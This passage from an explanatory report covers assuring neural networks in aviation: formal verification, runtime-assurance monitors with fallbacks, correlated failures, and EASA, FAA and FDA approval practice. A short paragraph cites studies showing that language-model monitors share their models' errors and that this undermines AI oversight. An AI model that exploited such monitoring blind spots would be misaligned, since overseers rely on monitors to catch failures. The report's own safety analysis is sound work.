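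*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how Collins verified this network. The team turned the requirements into mathematical properties. Stability, for instance, means that a small error in the sensor readings must not change the estimate by more than a set amount. Monotonicity means, roughly, that signs of faster wear must not lengthen the estimated life.

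These requirements apply to all inputs, but proving them everywhere at once was too difficult, so Kirov and colleagues checked them in a region around each point in the test set. For each region they combined bound calculations with simulations that searched for counterexamples. They left open how well the local results represent the whole input space, so the approach still depends on a representative test set.

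Collins also contributed a set of these problems to VNN-COMP. In some, up to 16 readings change by as much as 40%. Others require the estimate to stay in a stated range whenever the inputs stay in theirs. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

EASA concludes in its project summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour under its learning assurance objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. The trial supports both conclusions, but a small network for maintenance planning is a much easier case than one that finds a runway.

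Darren Cofer of Collins, one of Kirov's co-authors, takes a similar position. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) argues that networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could qualify even for level A, if developers follow the full learning assurance process and can justify that the network has no unintended behaviour. Proofs or extremely dense test data could provide this justification. Cofer considers camera networks the hardest to verify because they are large and their requirements are difficult to write.

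Verifiers have found faults in other aerospace projects too. Cofer reports on a Boeing collision-avoidance network examined with the verifier Marabou. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Boeing, used another verifier to find the conditions in which two Boeing systems are safe and counterexamples where they are not. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used Marabou to measure how much the inputs of a satellite's fault-detection networks can change before the output becomes unstable.

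### From pixel noise to camera movement

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when the brightness values in a given photograph change slightly. If the permitted change is 1/255, each value can move by one of its 255 steps. A cloud that darkens the picture by 10% can move values by 25 steps, so the proof doesn't cover the darkened picture. Proofs for 1,000 photographs cover only slight variations of those photographs, and the next photograph from a real approach will almost certainly fall outside them all. Durand and colleagues make the related objection that pixel noise can represent sensor errors but not changes in brightness, colour saturation or scale.

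Engineers can instead prove properties over changes that have a physical meaning. For brightness, they put an extra layer in front of the network. This layer takes a single number, *b*, and adds it to every pixel of a fixed photograph. The combined network has only one input, so the verifier can split its range finely even though *b* changes the whole picture. One VNN-COMP benchmark does something similar with a generative network that slants handwritten digits.

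Another benchmark, MetaRoom, covers small camera movements in rooms reconstructed in three dimensions. In an example from the benchmark's description, each region allows the camera to move 0.01 millimetres in either direction, so a developer would need 50,000 regions to cover one metre along a single line. The method deals with the right kind of change, but it would have to cover far larger movements to be useful for a landing aircraft.

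### Requirements without a definition of a runway

Local robustness is also easier to specify because it reuses the label of the original photograph. A developer would rather prove that the network finds the runway in every image that contains one, but nobody can define the set of all such images in terms of pixels, which stating this property would require.

Generated images offer one way to avoid defining a vehicle in pixels. In the vehicle benchmark, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property requires this estimate to stay close to the distance given to the generator. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces glare on a wet road, the proof does not apply there, so the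 developer still has to show that the generated pictures are representative.

Engineers can also state the requirement for the aircraft instead of the image, and verify the whole control loop. The autopilot that steers by the two-unit network shows how this works. Let *x* be the aircraft's distance in metres to the right of the centreline, and suppose the autopilot moves it left by half the network's output at each step:

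new *x* = *x* − *f*(*x*)/2

The requirement is that an aircraft within 10 metres of the centreline stays within 10 metres. With the correct network, *f*(*x*) = *x*, the new distance is *x*/2, which lies between −5 and 5. The aircraft is still within 10 metres after the step, so the same proof covers every later step. With the wrong network, |*x*|, an aircraft 10 metres to the left moves to 15 metres, which is a counterexample. The requirement distinguishes the two networks without specifying what either should output.

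VNN-COMP has a benchmark of this kind, called cersyve, for control systems described by two to six variables. A network marks certain states as safe, and the verifier must prove that every marked state respects the safety limits and that the controller never leads from a marked state to an unmarked one. Three tools solved all 12 problems in 2026. Christensen and colleagues also cite proofs that simplified versions of the ACAS networks avoid collisions in a closed loop. But a comparison they cite found no tool for this task that was both complete (able in principle to settle every case) and fast enough for large problems.

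Proofs about a control loop depend on a mathematical model of the aircraft and its surroundings. In the autopilot example, the aircraft stays within the 10-metre limit if gusts push it up to 5 metres per step, but may not if they push it 6 metres. Another VNN-COMP benchmark, on the stability of a small drone, replaces the drone's physics with a network trained to imitate them. Its proofs apply to the real drone only if the developer also accounts for the error in that imitation.

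### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Verifiers usually assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. Rounding can invalidate a proof about a large network when the network's output comes very close to the limit.

Developers can allow for rounding error with a margin. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.001 and the limit is 2.5, they only need to prove that the output stays below 2.499 in real arithmetic. They also have to verify the inference model, because storing the weights with fewer digits can change the output much more than rounding during the calculation.

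The verifier's calculations can also be wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee a correct result. PyRAT, one of the three tools that solved every ACAS Xu problem, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor but relies on graphics processors for large networks.

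Rounding also affected the rules of VNN-COMP. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to stay exactly within the region and ran every counterexample on the same version of the same software. Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline results can still depend on details of the calculation.

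Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. The organisers judged that 94 answers from fourth-placed NeuralSAT and one from the winner were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Five of the 13 tools had no such answers. These counts may be too low, because the right answer is usually unknown, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks reduce this problem. One hides known counterexamples where simple searches are unlikely to find them, and the other turns 3-SAT problems with known answers into networks.

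A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check each step. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring these proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. An aviation team could then concentrate on qualifying the checker under DO-330, instead of a large verifier that changes every year.

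## What protects the system when the evidence is incomplete?

The developer of a neural network that interprets camera images usually has a good test score and perhaps some proofs about how the network responds to small changes in particular photographs. Neither shows that dangerous errors are as rare as the safety assessment requires. The system can still be safe if something stops the network's errors from reaching the controls, and the developer then has to show less about the network itself.

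EASA calls this protection safety risk mitigation. The agency accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough. Under objective SRM-01, developers must judge whether the risk remaining after learning assurance and explainability is acceptable. Extra protection is more likely to be necessary if the system has a lot of authority or a critical function. Under SRM-02, they add any protection needed, such as a monitor with a traditional backup system or a way for the user to switch the function off. They may use this protection to make up for incomplete learning assurance, but not for an incomplete safety assessment.

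### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

The usual design is called runtime assurance. The standards organisation ASTM sets it out in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), also known as F3269. The network is the "complex function", ASTM's term for anything that has not been through accepted design assurance. Four conventionally assured components surround it, and they work in this order:

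1. The input manager collects sensor data, checks that the readings are consistent and passes them on.
2. The safety monitor watches the network's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both, and compares them with limits that the designers set in advance.
3. While all is well, the switch passes the network's output to the rest of the aircraft.
4. If the monitor detects a problem, it tells the switch to use the recovery function instead, a simpler program that keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

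The autopilot that steers by a two-unit network can illustrate how designers set the limits. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 20 metres of the runway's centreline and can drift sideways at up to 3 metres per second. The protection takes one second to react, and the recovery function needs another 2 metres to stop the drift. The monitor must therefore act at 15 metres:

20 − 3 × 1 − 2 = 15

If the position the monitor receives can be wrong by 4 metres, the monitor must act at 11 metres. With the faulty network, which computes |*x*|, an aircraft left of the centreline drifts further left until the monitor takes control away from the network. Engineers can show that this works without inspecting the network's weights.

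The assurance work shifts from the network to the other components. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the standard from the perspective of members of its working group. If the network's function calls for level A, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet level A, which is practical when they are short, ordinary programs. The designers must also confirm that, in every condition in which the network will operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must develop it or prohibit operation in that condition.

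The 2017 edition of the standard advised manufacturers to minimise false triggers of the monitor because unnecessary interventions undermine users' confidence. It also treated repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the network was not working properly.

One example in the standard is a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the protection ends the flight so that the drone cannot reach a populated area. The monitor needs only the drone's position, so the complexity of the rest of the software does not matter.

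### A lookup table of known mistakes

When a network replaces a table, a list of the network's mistakes can protect the system. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues built such "safety nets" for two simplified collision-avoidance systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They compared each system's network with the original table at every grid point.

The networks were trained on every entry in the tables, with no separate test set, because they only had to memorise a finite list. In operation, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point, checks whether the list holds a correction for it, and uses the network's answer only if there is no correction.

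| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per answer on a workstation's processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both systems fit into the memory of a recent flight management computer and have a full second to produce each answer. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink VCAS to about 20 MiB. A worse network would need more corrections, but the combined system would still give the right answer at every grid point. The generalisation gap that EASA asks developers to bound is therefore zero at those points.

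Between grid points, the guarantee depends on rounding inputs to the nearest point. HCAS uses 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing. If they are evenly spaced, they lie 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that shifts the other aircraft's calculated position nearly 800 feet sideways. The original systems interpolate between grid points instead of rounding, and Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the space between points to future work.

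The test cases are also much smaller than the real systems. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second and has 53,792 grid points per network, while a comparable grid for the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion. The method's greatest limit is that it needs a complete table of correct answers to start from, which nobody has for pictures of runways.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

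A monitor for a camera network can instead check whether the input resembles the data used to develop and test the network. EASA wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution (EXP-05). It must also monitor whether the outputs stay within their expected performance limits (EXP-06) and whether the network's confidence is high enough (EXP-07).

Checking each of a network's internal values against its training range is simple but misses unusual combinations. Suppose two values each vary between 0 and 10 in training and are always nearly equal. An image that produces 9 and 1 passes both range checks, although no training image produced a similar pair. A distance-based detector compares the pair with the stored pairs from training images and raises an alarm if the nearest is too far away.

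Using the network's own confidence takes less work but is less reliable. The network that Luettig and colleagues trained to recognise LEDs was mostly 100% confident when they connected a motor. In 2023, Jingyang Zhang and colleagues compared many detectors on ImageNet in the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. On the scale used in the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, where guessing scores 0.5, confidence alone scored about 0.85 at picking out clearly different pictures, and the best add-on method scored about 0.96. On new categories that resembled the familiar ones, the scores were about 0.76 and 0.78.

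Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary approaches. In 100,000 approaches it catches 95 unfamiliar ones, misses 5 and raises 4,995 false alarms, so 98% of its alarms are false. The designers can raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but then the detector misses more unfamiliar approaches.

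Unfamiliar inputs are also not always the ones a network gets wrong. A network may locate a strange-looking runway correctly but misplace an ordinary one, and an out-of-distribution detector gives no warning of the error on the ordinary runway.

### When the network and the monitor fail together

Suppose a network fails once in 1,000 cases and its monitor misses a failure once in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one undetected failure in a million, but only if the failures are independent. The general rule is

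P(undetected failure) = P(network fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the network has failed)

If the haze that causes errors in the network also causes errors in the monitor, the monitor might miss a tenth of the network's failures. Undetected failures would then occur in one case in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if the two failed independently. The monitor's average performance over all cases does not reveal this, because the network's failures may be the cases where the monitor is least reliable.

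*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption on ordinary software. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each passed 200 acceptance tests, then ran one million more tests. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed.

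If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one program from Irvine also failed every one of those. If those two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

The students had worked separately but had trouble with the same parts of the problem. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

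The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating what it had involved. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but less so than the multiplication suggests.

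Neural networks can also fail together because developers often train them on similar data with similar methods. The largest studies of this are on language models, so they are only indirect evidence about networks that process camera images. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

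A second copy of the same model adds almost no protection. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), when at least one of two copies failed a mission, both failed 90% of the time. Using a different model reduced this overlap, but also switching vendors did not reduce it significantly further. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example of two steps that each fail 5% of the time. At the correlation measured in that paper, both fail in 1.67% of cases, compared with 0.25% if they failed independently. A second step used to check the first would therefore miss a third of its failures.

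Looking inside the models has not solved the problem of shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests probes, small detectors that read a model's internal values. With probes, the share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The share fell because the probes were more accurate than the models' answers, although their errors were at least as correlated.

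A monitor that uses different information is more promising than a second network that uses the same image. Haze can degrade the image, for example, but it does not affect satellite navigation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) considers a related case, an autonomous vehicle with a verified safety layer that checks for obstacles. If the layer also uses a learned function to find the lanes, it can tell whether an obstacle is in the vehicle's own lane, but it can no longer be assumed to be free of faults. The safety proof still holds if the lane function fails independently of the function that the layer protects.

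Developers can measure the overlap by running the monitor on the network's known failures. Suppose the network fails once in 1,000 cases. If the monitor catches all of 100 independent failures, the rule of three puts its miss rate at about 3% at most, which supports a combined failure rate of one in 33,000. To support one in a million, the monitor would have to catch 3,000 out of 3,000. Collecting that many failures takes about three million cases, as many as testing the combined system directly. This is why Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

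### The human supervisor

A pilot seems to be a good independent check on a neural network, because people and networks learn differently. Some evidence supports this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites experiments in which altered images that reliably fool networks influenced people much less, and only under severe time limits. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of older language models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also stresses that a particular reviewer's independence from a particular machine needs to be measured, and that a badly organised review easily destroys it.

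A pilot in fog sees no more than the camera does, so fog can make both fail at once. The pilot also has little time to react. An airliner on final approach covers about 70 metres per second. If the pilot needs five seconds to notice an error, understand it and take over, the aircraft travels 350 metres and descends about 18 metres in that time. Boeing relied on the crew as the fallback in the 737 MAX and assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and react within seconds.

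Automation can make the pilot's task harder. EASA expects that as a system gains authority, its users will become less aware of the logic behind its actions. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants authorities to ask whether people can realistically perform their expected role in abnormal conditions. Developers of the remotely supervised or unsupervised Level 3 systems in EASA's proposed Issue 03 cannot count on someone on board to take over.

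### Functions without a fallback or a simple check

Runtime assurance works best when the system can stop or hand over control without causing harm. The first two rows below come from Knight and Leveson, the third is the cargo drone, and the last three are invented.

| Function | Simple check | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Flaps and slats of the Airbus A310 | Two programs agree | Disconnect and land with backup procedures |
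| Railway signals near Gothenburg | Two programs agree | Turn the signals red |
| Keeping a drone in its permitted area | Position is inside the boundary | End the flight |
| Camera guidance high on an approach | Satellite navigation gives a similar position | Climb away and try again |
| Camera guidance after total engine failure | Satellite navigation gives a similar position | None, because the aircraft cannot climb away |
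| Reporting that a taxiway is clear | None | Stop |

In the last two rows, monitoring fails for different reasons. After an engine failure, the monitor may detect a bad output in time, but there is nothing safer to switch to. On the taxiway, stopping is safe, but the monitor would have to recognise anything that might be in the way, which is the network's own task. A second network could attempt this, but ASTM's rule would require it to have the same assurance level as the function it protects, which leaves the original problem of assuring a neural network.

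Some errors are also too small for a simple check to detect. If satellite navigation can be wrong by 10 metres, it cannot reveal a 5-metre error in the network's estimate of the runway's position, which may matter just before touchdown. The designers can restrict the network to conditions where the check is accurate enough, or use the network's output only as advice. Otherwise, the case for safety depends on the evidence about the network itself.

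### Recording and drift in service

A monitor deals with errors as they happen, but conditions can also change over time. An airport may install new lights, or a camera lens may become scratched. EASA therefore asks developers to provide for recording (EXP-09). The operator uses the data to check that people are using the system safely, the developer uses it to look for unexpected behaviour and drift in the inputs, and accident investigators use it to reconstruct what happened. Recording should continue for as long as the system operates. The records must be detailed enough to show the sequence of inputs and outputs during any deviation, and those for accident investigation must survive a crash. Another provision, ORG-03, requires the organisation to use the data for a continuous safety assessment and resolve the problems it finds.

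Developers can use the same statistical tests as before to compare recorded brightness or weather with the original data. The tests can show whether the inputs have changed, but not whether the network now makes more mistakes. To measure mistakes, developers need the right answers, which a landing system can sometimes obtain afterwards by working out the aircraft's true path from its navigation records.

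Common errors show up quickly. In a fleet with 1,000 landings a day, an error rate that rises from 1% to 2% produces about 20 errors a day instead of 10, which is noticeable within days. But if the rate of a dangerous error rises from one in ten million landings to one in a million, the same fleet will see it only once every 2.7 years on average.

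## What do regulators accept today?

A dangerous error may be too rare to show up in years of service, so regulators must decide beforehand which networks to allow. As of December 2026, aviation authorities accept only networks whose parameters stay fixed in service. The few networks known to have been accepted give advice or warnings and do not control the aircraft.

### EASA's limits

EASA's Levels 1 to 3 describe how much authority a system has and are separate from assurance levels A to E. An alerting system that never operates the controls is Level 1, but might still need assurance level B if a wrong alert could badly mislead the crew.

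For now, EASA will not approve a network that needs assurance level A or B. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer quote this limit in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* and attribute it to limited experience and a lack of accepted techniques. The network must also finish learning before anyone installs it. A developer may release a better version later, but only as a controlled and documented change.

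EASA also does not let a developer assign a network a lower level just because it is one part of a larger system. Dmitriev and colleagues did something close to this when they paired two level D networks to reach level C, so EASA would probably not accept their argument as it stands.

Proposed Issue 03 does not appear to lift either limit. EASA's June 2026 announcement mentions no change to the permitted assurance levels or to learning in service. Adding reinforcement learning does not require such a change, because a model can learn in a simulator and then stay frozen. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the flight training industry, EASA calls the limits deliberate boundaries and confirms that its rule proposal contains both. If both limits stay, a Level 3 system could act with nobody on board, but only where its failure would be no worse than major.

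Systems with more authority may take much longer to approve. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 systems before 2035. Developers who follow the Level 2 guidance today may therefore wait nearly a decade for approval.

### The AI Act and NPA 2025-07

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, came into force in August 2024. It classes AI safety components in aircraft as high-risk, but most of its obligations do not apply to aircraft directly. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules about such systems. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The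 developer of a landing system therefore still deals with EASA, and is subject to the Act's high-risk requirements only through aviation rules.

EASA is still writing those rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets the terms for this work and names Issue 02 as the basis, so learning assurance is moving from guidance to regulation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

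The first proposal describes what trustworthy AI requires in general, but does not attach those requirements to the existing regulations for aircraft, air traffic control or airports. The second proposal is meant to do that. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had still not published its responses in September. The second proposal had not been published either.

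In the meantime, EASA can write requirements for a particular project. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, a binding requirement that an authority adds when its existing rules do not cover a new technology. EASA wrote it after a company proposed putting a neural network into a small aircraft, because the rules for small aircraft did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. The special condition is three pages long and mainly requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the Level 1 guidance. Those objectives are therefore compulsory for that applicant, although EASA presents them to everyone else as guidance.

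### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

Industry's own standard for machine learning is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA that they aimed to publish it in June 2026, although reviewers had sent about 1,800 comments on the first ballot. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which covers the European half of the joint committee, still listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

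The draft standard follows the same W-shaped process as EASA's guidance. A team first does the usual safety assessment of the aircraft's functions. If the result is above level C, the team cannot use the standard. The standard requires more evidence when a failure would have a greater effect on safety. It covers only offline supervised learning and leaves cybersecurity and human factors to other documents.

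Once the team has verified the trained model, it follows the established standards for software and hardware, but it must also compare the installed model with the trained one after integration. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that separate checks of the code and the processor cannot show that the models match, because the code and the processor may each meet their own specification and still, together, produce outputs slightly different from the trained model's.

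SAE International and EUROCAE also state that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They equate safety in machine learning with performance against thresholds and accepted errors. Under this view, a sign detector that misses 4% of signs is correct if its requirement allows 5%, and the engineers who assess the whole system must decide whether 5% is safe.

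Neither EASA nor the FAA has promised to accept the finished standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worried mainly that the standard would arrive too late to support its rulemaking, and also wants it to keep covering air traffic management. The FAA objects to the emphasis on the development process and would prefer more evaluation of the finished product. There is no agreement yet on levels A and B. EUROCAE plans three follow-up documents for mid-2027. One will analyse what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, which EASA's proposed Issue 03 already addresses.

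### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA began working on machine learning in about 2022, later than EASA, and chose to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA says developers should use existing methods unless these are clearly insufficient, begin with frozen networks in low-criticality functions, and gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones or cargo flights. It also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design it.

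When a project raises a question the rules do not answer, the FAA and the applicant work out the answer in an issue paper, which records the problem and how the applicant will show that the product complies. The paper applies to that project, whereas a published standard is available to everyone.

The FAA has told industry which properties of a trained model it wants to see measured. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six:

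| Property | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error in use |
| Level of confidence | How far the applicant can rely on the calculated output, as a number |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
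| Data completeness | That the data cover the whole range of valid inputs |

EASA asks for nearly all of this too, so the two authorities disagree more about how much development records should count than about test results. A weakness of the FAA's list is that it defines unintended behaviour as what happens outside the ODD. A network that finds runways partly by the hangars beside them does so inside its ODD, so this dependence would count as intended behaviour until somebody measured an error at an airport without hangars.

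The FAA is also funding research into arguments that start from the finished product. Paul, Prince and colleagues apply the Overarching Properties (intent, correctness and innocuity) to a hypothetical system that uses AI to align an aircraft with the runway. Their report is not policy, but it fits the FAA's preference for evaluating what the developer delivers.

The American approach helps the first applicant, who does not have to wait for a standard, but the next one may have to negotiate many of the same points. Europe's approach is slower to start but should make later approvals more predictable. A manufacturer that sells in both markets has to satisfy both authorities. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated certification could cost enough to keep machine learning out of aircraft. They want the authorities to recognise each other's findings under an existing US-EU agreement and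 to run joint pilot projects.

### Which airborne networks have authorities approved?

The clearest case comes from Brazil, where the civil aviation agency, ANAC, announced a special condition for AI on 29 December 2025, when it approved an Embraer system that uses neural networks. The system warns pilots during landing if the aircraft may be unable to stop on the remaining runway. Its networks are multilayer perceptrons, a simple type in which each unit receives the outputs of all the units in the previous layer. The networks are frozen, and the system has no access to the controls.

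In July 2026, AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* reported that EASA had approved a system with the same name and purpose for the Embraer E2, after its Brazilian certification. Air Data News' *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets* adds that European airlines can now put it into service. ANAC's announcement does not name the aircraft model, but the manufacturer, function and order of events match. This is therefore very probably the same system, and so the first neural network EASA has approved for an airliner. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois had named runway overrun alerts as the likely first application.

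ANAC did not publish the assurance level, the size of the networks or any test results, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence satisfied it.

The function itself explains part of the decision. Stopping distance follows from physics. An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second needs

70² / (2 × 2) = 1,225 metres

At 75 metres per second, the aircraft needs 1,406 metres to stop, or 1,875 metres on a slippery runway where it can slow by only 1.5 metres per second every second. The full calculation has many more inputs, such as wind, weight and the path of the approach, but engineers can work out the right answer for as many cases as they like. ANAC gives speed and low memory use as the reasons for choosing networks, which suggests that they replace a calculation that takes more time and memory. If so, the developers could check the networks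 against that calculation, and they did not have to specify what a runway looks like in an image.

An American case follows the same pattern. Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, to replace an algorithm that needs much more computing. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its ODD, and the training data and process, along with test results against the requirements. After more than a year of work, Collins and the FAA agreed on an issue paper that covers several types of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network still had to meet the normal level of assurance.

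An approved issue paper settles how Collins may show compliance, but it is not approval of a product on sale. Kyle Ford of Collins describes the project in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) as a test of the certification path. Collins chose the altitude function because it was not new.

Networks that interpret camera images have made less progress towards approval. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for a system that spots other aircraft in camera images and alerts the pilot of a small plane. There appears to be no public announcement that an authority has certified it. The known successes so far involve numerical inputs and a known right answer, so they give little indication of how an authority would judge a network for which people have to supply the right answers.

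### The pilots' objection to black boxes

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, considers a system unsuitable for safety-critical work if it is a black box, meaning that people cannot understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. In its comments to Halldale, it argues that AI should meet the same standards as any other aviation system, and that calling something AI is no reason to accept less control or understanding. The association also fears that a system at the edge of its ODD may stop giving answers, or invent one without telling the crew. It wants people to keep sole authority over decisions.

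Companies that build such systems think this approach examines the wrong thing. Evans reports that at an American business aviation conference in 2025, Ford argued that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. In Ford's view, pilots care that the function works and that they get an alert when it fails. Ford also pointed out that a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input. Jean-Guillaume Durand, lead author of the Durand study and now at the air taxi company Joby Aviation, added that other hardware and software should surround the network, detect its faults and switch to a safe mode.

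A network's output is repeatable, but this only means that a test result will still hold tomorrow for the same image, and the pilots are asking about images that nobody has tested. The two-unit network that steers an aircraft off the runway is just as repeatable as the correct one. The argument about behaviour is better, because authorities already accept equipment that pilots do not understand in detail. But somebody does understand that equipment, and reviewers can read its code. Assurance of a network has to rely more on its behaviour in tests, which cannot provide enough evidence about rare failures.

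Taken literally, the pilots' demand would exclude every neural network of useful size, because no current method fully explains what one computes. A more modest demand, that pilots be told what a system does, is reasonable for any technology. Before the first 737 MAX crash in 2018, Boeing had not told pilots about the software that pushed the nose down, although engineers could read its code. EASA's position is closer to this modest demand: the developer has to explain the system's outputs and limits to the people who use it, and add other protection where nobody can fully explain the model.

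### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more experience approving AI. Its public list passed 1,200 AI-enabled devices in mid-2025. About three-quarters are for radiology, such as devices that flag a possible bleed in a brain scan.

Most of these devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. Any new technology must not raise different questions of safety. The manufacturer usually provides evidence by testing the finished software on stored images and comparing its results with specialists' judgements. The FDA also expects documents about software development and risk, but nothing as extensive as the W-shaped process.

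Public records suggest that the tests are often narrow. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's summaries for 130 AI devices. The summaries for 126 of them described only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the test. The summaries for 93 did not report testing at more than one site. Among the summaries that gave the number of patients, the median was about 300. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published. The number of sites matters a great deal because the pneumonia network that had partly learned to recognise the hospital would have passed a test at the hospitals where it trained.

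A new kind of device with no equivalent needs stronger evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, with targets fixed in advance:

| | Target | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the system identified | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
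| Patients without it whom the system cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system therefore missed about one case in eight, and the trial could not rule out a true detection rate slightly below the target. This was still acceptable because many people with diabetes never have their eyes examined, and those who are examined come back for another examination, so there is often another chance to detect a missed case.

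The FDA also has a procedure for updates, which aviation lacks. Since the law changed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

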